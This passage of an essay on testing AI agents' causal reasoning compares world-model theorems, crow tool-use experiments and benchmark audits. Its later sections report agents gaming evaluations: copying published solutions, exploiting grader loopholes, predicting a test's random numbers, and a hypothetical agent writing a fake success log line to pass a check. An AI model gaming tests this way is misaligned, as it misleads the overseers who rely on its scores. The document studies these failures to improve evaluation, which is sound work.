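Language-model agents often choose partly at random, and they rarely see the full state of a server. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both situations, provided δ is below one half. With a δ of one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two bets for every k, and its choices would reveal nothing. The new guarantee is also weaker. For the hundred restarts with a δ of 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never chooses at random.

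The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. The agent needs the probability only to choose its first action. After that, it can act at random until it has made all the required attempts, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result. Most real agents work under limits on time or steps, so this extension is less relevant to them than it first appears.

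### From a theorem to a benchmark score

The best repair rate in SREGym, 78.5%, is an average over 90 faults, while δ limits the failure rate on every goal, relative to an ideal agent whose success rate nobody knows. We therefore can't infer that δ is 21.5%. Even a perfect score would not establish a limit for every goal. If the 90 faults were a random sample from a larger set, 90 successes would show with 95% confidence that the agent fails on at most about 3.3% of that set, but it could still fail every time on the faults in that 3.3%. The experiment with 20 states gives some hope that good average performance is enough, but it averaged over goals chosen to reveal the model.

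The 2025 theorem also requires many goals in one environment, whereas a repair benchmark usually sets one goal, restoring the service, in many environments. A script that always enters 8080 and restarts can achieve that goal in the original payment test, but it would fail if the evaluator asked for the service to run on port 8090 or for the gateway to refuse all connections. An evaluator could get closer to the theorem's conditions by keeping the service the same and changing the request. Experiments that alter tasks for real agents, covered in a later section, do some of this.

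Even if an agent met every condition of the theorem, it might not use a world model to plan. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes one. In the restart example, an agent could place every bet correctly by looking up answers in a table with eleven rows, one for each k from 0 to 10, and an evaluator could still recover 0.7 from it. A table for every possible goal would be impossibly large, since the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But the proof needs only about n goals for each transition, so an agent could succeed on those goals by memorizing the answers. To tell whether an agent consults a model when it chooses, researchers would have to study its internal computation.

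The recovered model also covers only one environment, so it falls short of general causal reasoning. A perfect model of the payment service would not help an agent fix a blocked drain. People often transfer causal knowledge from one kind of object to another, such as from cups to bowls. Lange and Kording argue that standard causal models express such analogies awkwardly at best. An agent could meet the conditions of either theorem without being able to draw these analogies.

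The two theorems require different causal knowledge, even for a single environment. If the payment service's queue and its response time always rise together, an agent can predict both after a restart without knowing which drives the other. That is enough to pursue goals in the existing system, but not to predict the response time after an engineer caps the queue. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Success on many requests is therefore weaker evidence of causal understanding than success after many kinds of change to the system.

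The theorems are easier to use to show that an agent lacks a good model than to show that it has one. Suppose the payment agent switches at k = 3 in one wording of the ten-restart goal and at k = 9 in another. No single probability of a restart working fits both choices. Whatever the true probability is, on at least one of these goals the agent achieves little more than a twentieth of the best possible success rate. An evaluator can find this contradiction without knowing how often restarts work. The impossible street map recovered from the taxi-trained models exposed a similar failure.

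## What experiments on animal tool use found

The theorems assume an observer who can set an agent one goal after another. But psychologists who study crows get only a few dozen trials from a handful of birds, so they rely on small sets of tasks that distinguish between explanations. Much of their work concerns the New Caledonian crow, which makes tools from twigs and leaves to pull prey out of holes. Its skill could come from causal reasoning, from a talent confined to tools, or from habits and surface cues.

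### The trap-tube and the trap-table

In the trap-tube task, food lies in a horizontal tube with a hole in its floor. The animal has to get the food out with a stick, and if it drags the food over the hole, the food drops into a trap. An animal that succeeds may understand that objects fall when nothing holds them up. It may instead have learned to move food away from a visible mark that happens to accompany the trap.

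Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?*, gave six crows a tube with two traps, only one of which opened onto the tube. Three birds learned to avoid the open trap. The team then removed features that had accompanied success without causing it, such as a blue rim around the hole, and the three birds still chose correctly. They failed one variation, in which they had to choose between two open holes, one with a base that trapped the food and one that food would pass straight through.

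The last test was the trap-table, where a crow had to choose between two pieces of food, one of which lay behind a hole. The table had the same causal structure as the tube but a different colour, shape and material. The same three crows solved it. In a separate 2008 study, great apes had solved both a tube and a table without any sign of applying what they had learned on one to the other. Animals usually extend a learned response to things that look like the original. Since the table didn't look like the tube, the crows had probably learned something more abstract than a visual cue.

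The team then tested two other explanations. One was that crows naturally avoid holes, and that six birds had been too few to reveal it. The other was that the three successful birds were simply cleverer than the rest. Eight untrained crows tried the trap-table, with 20 trials each, and none did better than chance, which makes both explanations less likely. If half of all crows could solve the table without first learning the tube, all eight would fail in only one of 256 such samples. If a quarter could, all eight would fail about one time in ten, so the small sample does not rule out the second explanation.

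The other possibility was a spatial rule, such as "don't pull food that is in front of a hole", which a crow could follow without understanding why holes matter. Before the table test, the team had turned the tube upside down, so that the hole was in its ceiling and could not trap the food. The three crows then showed no significant preference for either end. This counts against a rule about holes in general, but not against a rule about holes in the floor, which also predicts success on the table.

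### Evidence against reasoning about hidden causes

Twelve years later, the lead researcher reviewed the evidence in *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) and was more sceptical. Daniel Povinelli had claimed in 2000 that chimpanzees learn which events go together but do not explain them by unobservable causes such as gravity or force. Taylor found growing evidence that New Caledonian crows have the same limitation.

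The trap-tube results still held, but the variation that the crows failed now mattered more. A crow that understood falling should have known that a hole without a base cannot trap anything. The original paper had already concluded that the birds knew how the meat related to the hole but had not inferred gravity, and a 2008 news release carried by Scoop described their ability as between human-like reasoning and associative learning. By 2020, a second task had produced the same kind of error.

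In that task, crows first learned to release food by pushing down a platform with their beaks. When Auguste von Bayern and colleagues moved the platform out of reach in 2009, some birds dropped stones on it without having seen it done. These crows might have understood that the platform needs enough force, or only that something has to touch it. A bird that understands only the need for contact should ignore weight, and one crow did drop a feather. In 2016, Neilands and colleagues offered other crows heavy objects of one colour and light objects of another. The light ones could not trigger the platform, but none of the birds that solved the task preferred the heavy ones.

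Taylor did not conclude that crows can't reason about hidden causes. Other experiments suggest more ability than the platform task did. In one, crows judged how heavy objects were by watching them move in a breeze. In another, reported in *New Caledonian crows reason about hidden causal agents* (Taylor, Miller and Gray, 2012), crows reacted differently to a moving stick when a hidden person could have moved it, though other researchers have proposed associative explanations for this result.

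The work on crows therefore divides causal reasoning into two abilities, knowing that an action has an effect and representing why, and a successful agent might have only the first. The payment agent could know that a restart makes an edit take effect, and apply this to services it has never seen, without representing why. Its knowledge would then resemble the crows' knowledge of holes, and it might go wrong on a service that reads a new setting without a restart, as the crows did with a hole that had no base.

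### A talent for tools

In the wild, New Caledonian crows make their tools from plants and use them only to find food, so they may process causal information only when it concerns sticks and similar objects. *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea with a problem from one of Aesop's fables. Meat floated out of reach in a tube of water, and a crow could raise the meat by dropping in stones.

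None of the four crows tested dropped stones unprompted. The team then put stones on a ledge where the birds would knock them in by accident. After an average of about twelve accidents, the crows began to drop stones on purpose. They soon became selective about what they dropped and where. In their first 20 drops with a choice of stones, they chose large ones 88% of the time. In the first five trials of other tests, they dropped 61% of their stones into water and the rest into sand, and 65% of the blocks they dropped were heavy rubber rather than light polystyrene. Three of the four crows put a polystyrene block aside before they had ever seen one float.

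A crow that only repeats actions that have brought it food should also learn to treat a large stone as a sign of food. To test this, the team hid food in one of two tubes and always placed a large stone in front of the correct one. Over 20 trials, the three crows in this test chose the correct tube only 46% of the time. The team took this as evidence that crows learn faster when an object affects the food than when it only marks the food's location. However, a crow that drops a stone also handles it and sees the food rise at once, which might itself speed up learning. A second control, with tubes of water and sand, was inconclusive. The crows were right in 58% of drops and 56% of searches, partly because one bird had preferred to drop its stones into sand.

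Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, found a simpler explanation for some of the choices between objects. In the water task, their crows chose solid cubes over hollow frames 95% of the time, a sensible choice because solid cubes displace more water. They also preferred solid cubes in a platform task where only weight mattered and both kinds of object weighed the same. Three of these birds had not yet dropped anything into water. A preference for solid objects could explain both results, and a similar preference for stone-like objects could explain why the earlier crows put polystyrene aside. Neither preference would explain why some crows came to prefer water to sand. Crows can clearly learn to use tools other than sticks, but how far they understand them is much less certain.

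Comparing species is another way to look for a special skill. If tool use evolved together with better physical cognition, tool-using birds should outperform close relatives on a physical problem but not on general learning tasks. *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?* compared New Caledonian crows with carrion and hooded crows, which don't habitually use tools. The physical problem was to pull whichever of two canes had food inside its hook.

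| Task | New Caledonian crows that succeeded | Carrion and hooded crows that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the cane that will bring the food | 5 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| Reverse a learned colour choice | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Open an unfamiliar box | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 |

A special skill would produce this pattern. But the same researchers had found no such advantage in the Galápagos woodpecker finch, which probes for insects with twigs and cactus spines. Small tree finches, close relatives that don't use tools, did as well or better on most of the physical tasks. The crow comparison also has weaknesses. Most of the New Caledonian crows came from the wild, while the carrion crows were hand-raised. The canes were themselves tools, so birds unused to tools may have struggled to handle them. The five successful New Caledonian crows also did poorly when the canes changed. None passed the first or last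 of the four variations, so what they had learned was hardly a general understanding of hooks.

The skill may be narrower than "tool use" suggests. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a 2025 review, describes captive adult crows that used sticks proficiently but made no tools when researchers gave them pandanus leaves, the barbed material some wild crows use. An evaluator should likewise be wary of assuming that an agent trained to search the web can also repair servers, even though both involve tool calls.

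### Betty's hook

In 2002, a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, she did so after her mate had flown off with a suitable tool, and most children don't solve this problem until they are eight. Betty had apparently invented a solution with an unfamiliar material, and she became a textbook case of animal intelligence.

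The most important missing fact was what crows do in the wild. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten deliberately bent the stems. Most held the stem underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill, but one wedged its tools into holes and pulled them sideways, as Betty had done. Betty had also come from the wild as a young bird, so she may have been following a routine that her species uses on twigs, and wire keeps a much sharper bend than a twig.

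Rutz and colleagues don't claim that this settles the matter. In later trials, Betty bent straight aluminium strips and partly straightened U-shaped ones, which suggests that she adjusted her actions to the task. Rutz and colleagues also point out that the 2002 experiment would have supported a stronger conclusion if it had included a simple control, a task in which a straight wire worked, to see whether she bent it anyway.

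In experiments, crows paid limited attention to which way the barbs on their leaf tools faced. When they dropped a tool and picked it up the wrong way round, simple associative strategies explained how they corrected it. These results also count against the idea that wild crows hold the tools the right way round because they understand hooks. The usual orientation in the wild may just be a by-product of how they make the tool.

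### Why failures also mislead

When researchers turn the trap-tube upside down, the trap becomes harmless, and an animal that understands this might be expected to ignore it. Francisco Silva and colleagues reported in 2005 that adult humans fail this control and keep moving the food away from the trap. Adults understand gravity, but avoiding the trap does no harm, so they have no reason to stop. Similarly, if the payment agent restarted a service that would have loaded its new setting anyway, that would be weak evidence of ignorance, since a careful engineer might do the same.

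A change in procedure can also turn failure into success. Apes do much better on the trap-tube when they can pull the food towards them than when they have to push it away. Parrots have mostly failed trap-tube tasks, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* suggests that a habit of choosing one side may hide any understanding they have.

Crows were better at choosing between tubes in the water task when they had fewer objects to drop. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm*, found that crows failed to choose a narrow tube over a wide one, although each object raises the water further in the narrow tube. These crows had twelve objects, enough to get the food from either tube if they persisted. Logan and colleagues supplied four, enough for the narrow tube but not the wide one, and four of six crows chose the narrow tube more often than chance. Three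 of those four switched to the wide tube when the team later lowered the water in the narrow one so far that it no longer worked. The crows in the first study probably failed because the test gave them too little reason to choose.

An evaluator can easily make the same mistake with agents. With fifty tool calls, the payment agent could try every port in the log, but with four it has to choose well. The limit should still allow enough calls for a competent repair, since a limit of two would make every agent fail.

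### Testing for signatures

Most animal experiments test whether the animal gets the food. Taylor calls this success testing in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*. He argued in 2015 that it had led to much debate and little progress, because success alone doesn't reveal the process behind it. In signature testing, researchers look for the limits, errors and biases that a particular process would produce. They work out a mistake that one proposed process should cause and its rival should not, then give the animal a chance to make it. Several of the crow experiments work this way.

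| Task | Richer explanation | Simpler explanation | Error the simpler explanation predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap-tube | Understands falling | Avoids holes in the floor | Treats a hole without a base as a trap | Crows did not distinguish the holes |
| Dropping objects on a platform | Understands force | Aims for contact | Drops light objects as readily as heavy ones | No crow preferred heavy objects |
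| Solid or hollow objects in water | Understands displacement | Likes solid objects | Prefers solid objects where they have no advantage | Crows preferred them 95% of the time |
| Two linked tubes | Infers a hidden connection | Follows a colour | Fails when the colour goes, even with the connection in view | The one successful crow then failed |

The last row comes from an experiment by Logan and colleagues, in which a stone dropped into a wide tube raised the food in a narrow tube beside it because a hidden pipe connected the two. A second pair of tubes had no pipe, and coloured tape marked which pair was which. A crow called Kitty learned to choose the connected pair, but when the team removed the tape and exposed the pipe, she did no better than chance. Anyone who had counted only her successes on the first version would have concluded that she had inferred a hidden mechanism.

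An example with invented numbers shows why errors can be so informative. Suppose a crow that understands force picks a heavy object nine times in ten, while one that aims only for contact picks heavy and light objects equally often. Dropping five heavy objects and five light ones is then about 165 times as likely under the contact explanation. But either crow triggers the platform and gets the food as soon as it drops something heavy, so if both eventually succeed on every trial, the number of successes doesn't help to tell them apart.

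Signature testing also has weaknesses. An error counts against an ability only if subjects who have the ability avoid that error, and the adults who avoided the harmless trap show that researchers can misjudge which errors those are. Kitty's failure is also less conclusive than it seems, because the crows rarely bent down to look at the exposed pipe. A crow that avoids an error may still lack the richer ability, since it would pass the platform test by habit if researchers had rewarded it often enough for choosing heavy objects.

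### What carries over to AI agents

The control missing from Betty's test is easy to run on an agent. An evaluator can give the payment agent the same tools and a customer complaint, but with a service that is working properly. If the agent edits the port anyway, its earlier repairs probably followed a routine. If it checks the service and leaves it alone, its edits at least depend on whether there is a fault. Signature tests can also be used on agents, but the evaluator must work out the telltale error from the proposed process, because an error typical of crows or people may not be typical of a language model. Evaluators have begun to make similar changes to agents' tasks, as a later section describes.

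AI agents are much easier to test repeatedly than animals. A crow learns during an experiment and can't return to its earlier state. It may also become afraid of the apparatus, as one of the original four birds did in the stone-dropping study, and the team had to replace it. An evaluator can start a thousand copies of the payment agent, each with no memory of the others, and give different copies different versions of a fault. This removes the effects of practice and makes the measured success rate far more precise. But testing a thousand copies of one model is closer to running a thousand trials with one crow than to testing a thousand crows, so the results are little evidence of whether another model succeeds in the same way.

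An agent's history can sometimes be inspected too. Researchers needed more than a decade to discover that Betty's species bends tools in the wild. When a developer publishes a model's training data, an evaluator can search it for the payment service's error message and the usual fix. Most companies don't publish the data for their strongest models, so the evaluator often knows less about an agent's past than a field biologist knows about a crow's. Publishing a test also creates a problem that animal researchers don't face, because developers may train later models on its description, including the errors it was meant to catch. A signature test for agents may therefore need new, unpublished versions each time.

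Evolutionary arguments about animal tool use don't apply to language models. Psychologists had reason to expect special abilities in New Caledonian crows because the birds rely on tools for food, and they compared closely related species because shared ancestry rules out many other differences. A language model has no ancestors that lived by using tools. The closest equivalent is its training, which may have rewarded tool calls millions of times or not at all. Evaluators can sometimes change that training and measure the effect.

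## Checking whether the score requires the capability

An evaluator who credits the payment agent with a capability because it passed assumes that it could not have passed without that capability. That assumption is wrong if the agent can read a copy of the finished repair, or if the grader accepts a final message that merely claims the repair was made. Auditors check a benchmark's tasks, tools, graders and transcripts for such flaws. In 2025 and 2026 they found them in many well-known benchmarks, and also found tests that fail agents for correct work.

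### What a test has to guarantee

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, sets out the evidence an evaluator would need. The tasks should cover the whole ability, including the parts that are hard to score. Scores should predict something outside the test, such as how well the agent does real work. They should also correlate with scores on related tests but not with scores on unrelated ones. A benchmark of only port errors might measure port-error repair very well but would have poor construct validity as a test of server repair.

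Many benchmarks come without a clear statement of the ability they measure. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine coding benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse. Of the other eight, only two came with an explicit statement of what they measure, and Berndt and colleagues had to infer the rest from descriptions of the tasks. Seven of the eight report a pass rate. In this preliminary study, one person extracted the statements with a language model's help, and the results don't show that any of the benchmarks is invalid. But when the ability isn't stated, readers have to decide for themselves what ability the pass rate reflects.

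Protocol validity is a narrower property, which an evaluation has if success is impossible without the intended capability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to everything between the task and the score, including what the agent can look up, what it can change, what feedback it gets and how the grader works.

A test can have protocol validity for one capability and lack it for another. Suppose the payment agent can restore the shop only by correcting the port and restarting the service. Success then requires the ability to carry out that repair, but not causal reasoning, because a trained routine would also work. Protocol audits are therefore most useful for ruling out the simpler explanations and do little to distinguish causal reasoning from a special skill with tools.

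### An agent that does nothing

A simple check is to run an agent that plainly lacks the capability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* with τ-bench, a test of customer service in which a language model plays the customer. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024, *τ-bench*). Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and in those cases the database should stay unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent that ran on GPT-4o.

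This baseline affects how to interpret other scores. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, using the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, GPT-5 30% and o3 20%. If the 38% refers to the same tasks, GPT-5 and o3 did worse than an agent that did nothing. They may still have had much of the ability being tested. An agent that tries to help everyone will fail when it makes a forbidden change, but it can complete bookings that an idle agent never could. Separate scores for permitted and forbidden requests would show the difference.

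The 38% figure is for the original version of the test. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers later found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench and corrected them in τ-bench Verified. Evaluators still usually grade these tasks by the database's final state, so the do-nothing check is worth running on each new version.

Keren and colleagues also tested whether the tasks cover enough of the ability. They generated new tasks from a wider range of tool sequences, and Gemini-3-Flash's scores fell from between 0.82 and 0.94 on the existing tasks to between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. But they also made the simulated customers less cooperative and added misleading records to the database, so the drop reflects greater difficulty as well as unfamiliar sequences.

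Zhu and colleagues set two requirements for a sound score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability. Outcome validity means that the agent receives a pass if and only if it has solved the task. A test that fails a capable agent is therefore as faulty as one that passes an incapable agent. The researchers assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In one benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks.

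### From exposure to a misleading score

A weakness in a benchmark affects a score only if an agent benefits from it. HackDetect, an audit method built by Shao and colleagues, checks the records of a finished run for three linked events: the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the grader then awards credit that misleads readers about the capability. If the payment agent found the finished repair in a folder, copied it and passed, all three would be present. If it opened the folder but ignored the contents, the score would still be sound. A score can also mislead without exploitation, as when a grader gives full marks to an empty submission.

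HackDetect first selects suspicious passages from the transcript. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, then judges whether each passage shows a shortcut, whether the agent used it and whether the use earned credit. The judge has to cite specific records, and HackDetect checks that they exist. If there is also a score for the same task without the shortcut, Shao and colleagues calculate the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended.

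If the payment agent passed 90% of trials with the finished repair in reach and 60% without it, G would be 0.30.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. Their counts add up to 431 runs (18%) with a problem that affected the score. But 331 of these came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents often found the paper behind a research question and copied its solution. AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, had problems in 24 of 36 runs. The other benchmarks together had problems in 76 of 1,855 runs, about 4%. For five benchmarks, the team audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so even the 4% figure is not an estimate of how common shortcuts are.

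The headline figure of 67% for Frontier Science is the share of successful runs that the judge found to be misleading passes, which is about 34% of all 960 attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 283 of its 480 attempts (59%), and the judge considered about 93 of those passes clean (19% of attempts). If the judge's labels are right, GPT-5.5 would probably score between 19% and 59% without the shortcut, since it might have solved some of the other tasks unaided.

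The judge's labels are sometimes wrong. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, it flagged 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.94, compared with 0.72 for a judge that flagged every run in this sample. Corrected for chance, agreement between the judge and the human labels was about 0.55, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. This is below the 0.67 minimum that Caban recommends even for exploratory work. The judge did better on a set of machine-learning tasks, where it matched all 21 human labels, including those for agents that had read a hidden file without using it.

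In the remaining three of the 53 runs, the model recalled the answer without using any tool, which HackDetect does not try to detect. An audit of transcripts can catch an agent that looks up an answer, but usually not one that learned it in training.

The evidence on the size of the gap is thinner than the evidence that shortcuts exist. Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without the shortcut in only five cases:

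| Shortcut | G | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 | Rescoring after a check of the submission |
| A loophole in the scoring of EdgeBench | 0.859 | EdgeBench's developers |
| Feedback that gave away the hidden target in EdgeBench | 0.835 | EdgeBench's developers |
| A causal puzzle that listed causes before their effects | 0.621 | A test case that Shao and colleagues constructed |
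| Solutions copied from papers in Frontier Science | 0.447 | Runs on the same tasks that did not closely match the papers |

All five cases involved a known shortcut, so they show how large the gap can be, not how large it usually is. The Frontier Science figure also compares runs that did and did not draw on the paper, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the agents without access to it. The causal puzzle is still a useful warning. It was meant to test whether a method could work out causes from data, but one method scored 0.639 by relying on the order of the variables instead of inferring causes. Without that order, it scored 0.018.

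### Tools that don't work as described

Most audits assume that a simulated tool works as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects in the tools and one fault in a grader.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent tries to add an entry, the tool replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code changes the record. The benchmark's developers disclosed this in their paper, though not in anything the agent reads. The grader then uses the reply as evidence that the entry exists. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to about 71% across 12 models, therefore measure how often agents fill in and send requests correctly. This is a narrower skill than keeping a patient's record up to date.

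A false report of success can also put a careful agent at a disadvantage. If the payment agent's edit tool reported success without saving anything, an agent that reread the file would find the old port and might keep trying until it ran out of calls. An agent that relied on the tool's reply would stop, and a grader that relied on the same reply would pass it. Bellibatlu and colleagues later found a similar obstacle to checking in AgentDojo, a security benchmark. According to its description, one calendar tool removes cancelled events from the calendar, but the tools that list events still show them.

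It is less clear how much these defects change real scores. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, one tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but the code doesn't check this. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 sequences of calls that add data to a suspended line. The grader gave every sequence full marks until they repaired the tool, and then it failed them all. But none of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this defect, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any published score is wrong.

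The 34 tools are not a random sample either, since the team included two of the benchmarks in the audit because it already knew they had defects. The best estimate of how common defects are comes from AgentDojo, where further checks covered all 25 tools that change something. At least five did not match their descriptions. There may be more, because the automated checker missed most of the defects the team had planted to test it.

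### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. An agent reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, which is then graded by running hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

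They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. On these roughly 82 flawed problems, which make up 16% of the whole benchmark, a competent agent could do what the description asked and still fail.

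These flaws also helped expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not, and the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes about when that parameter was introduced. An agent relying only on the description would probably not have chosen it. Success on such a problem therefore suggests memory, just as a telltale error can reveal the rule a crow is following.

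OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. All three could reproduce an original fix or exact details of a problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier. This shows that the models had seen some of the material in training. It doesn't show that memory produced any particular success, because a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out. OpenAI reports evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but doesn't say by how much.

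An audit of frequent failures will mostly find tests that are too strict, so finding tests that are too lenient requires checking successes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems without a correct fix, and these errors distorted 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents under human supervision found that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct work, and others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

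If a model passes 80.3% of the tasks, then even by the lower count of broken tasks, at least 7.7% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Those passes could come from tests that check too little, good guesses, real skill or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. New training data would not prevent this contamination, because it happens during the test.

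### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators who catch an agent using a shortcut still have to decide how to score the run. METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to improve the result. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated those runs.

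| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption, if the figure is to measure the intended ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range | The model would have succeeded anyway |

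Counting every run in which the model cheated as a failure may underestimate its ability, because it may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Leaving these runs out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with software skills it may never have used.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. No later estimate for the model seems to have appeared. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR data accessed on 6 October 2026, dates the last logged update to 8 May.

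### What a shortcut leaves open

An agent that copies a repair may also be able to make it without copying, so the copied result doesn't show whether it has the ability. To find out, the evaluator has to block the shortcut and run the same task again. If the payment agent then passes 60% of trials, those successes are evidence of ability, even though its original 90% was inflated. If it passes none, the evaluator should check whether the change broke the task, for example because it removed a tool that a legitimate repair needs.

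A shortcut can also take considerable skill. Shao and colleagues distinguish between agents that come across useful information, agents that deliberately use it and agents that engineer a way to exploit it. In one of their constructed cases, an agent worked out how a test generated its random numbers and could then predict the best choice in every round. Its score was not a reliable measure of the intended ability, learning from the results of earlier choices. But the agent had to write a program, compare its predictions with what it saw, and use a representation of how the test produced its outcomes, which is closer to causal reasoning than remembering a fix would be.

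The agents that copied from papers in Frontier Science were good at searching for a source until they found one. That skill would be valuable in a research assistant, but it is different from being able to derive a result. Similarly, if the payment agent discovered that the grader checks only for a log line recording that a payment has arrived, and wrote that line itself, its score would be some evidence that it can work out how a check operates and defeat it, but no evidence that it can repair a payment service. The ability to defeat a check may matter more to a safety evaluator than the ability to repair a server. Establishing whether the agent meant to deceive anyone requires evidence from its transcript.

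## Removing tools, scaffolds and training

Even when an audit finds no shortcut, the payment agent's success may depend more on its tools, scaffold or training than on any reasoning about causes. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and measures how much performance drops. An evaluator could delete the repair instructions from the agent's prompt, take away its log tool, or use a version of the model from before it was trained with tools. If removing the instructions lowers the success rate from 90% to 50%, they contributed 40 percentage points, at least for this model with these tools.

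Removing a tool is informative only if the task is still possible without it. Without the edit tool, the payment agent can't change the port, so it scores zero whether or not it understands the service. Questions about pictures suit this kind of experiment better, because a model that can see the picture may be able to answer without a tool.

### Image agents with and without their tools

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that write short programs to manipulate an image or do a calculation. They ran each agent normally on 15 benchmarks of real-world scenes, printed text, charts and mathematics, then again with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a text-only model on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, with every tool call removed, so this model never learned to use tools, whereas the agents in the no-code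 runs had.

Neither removal lowered scores consistently. With its tools, DeepEyesV2 did better on the chart benchmark ChartQA (88.1 against 83.3 under the ban) and worse on the mathematics benchmark WeMath (37.8 against 43.1). Versions with similar scores can solve different problems, so the team also checked which problems each version solved. At least one of the two tool-free versions solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%.

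These overlaps favor the tool-free side, because a problem counts if either version solved it. The benchmark-level figures imply that, with tools banned, DeepEyesV2 solved about 85% of the problems it had solved with tools, and Thyme about 91%.

The team also compared the agent's results with its answers under the ban, using only the problems where it had called a tool.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
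|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Error corrected with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Error induced with tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| Problems with a tool call | 28,144 | 804 |

With tools, DeepEyesV2 therefore corrected about 2,620 errors and made about 2,650 new ones. Either the tools hurt about as often as they helped, or many answers varied by chance between runs.

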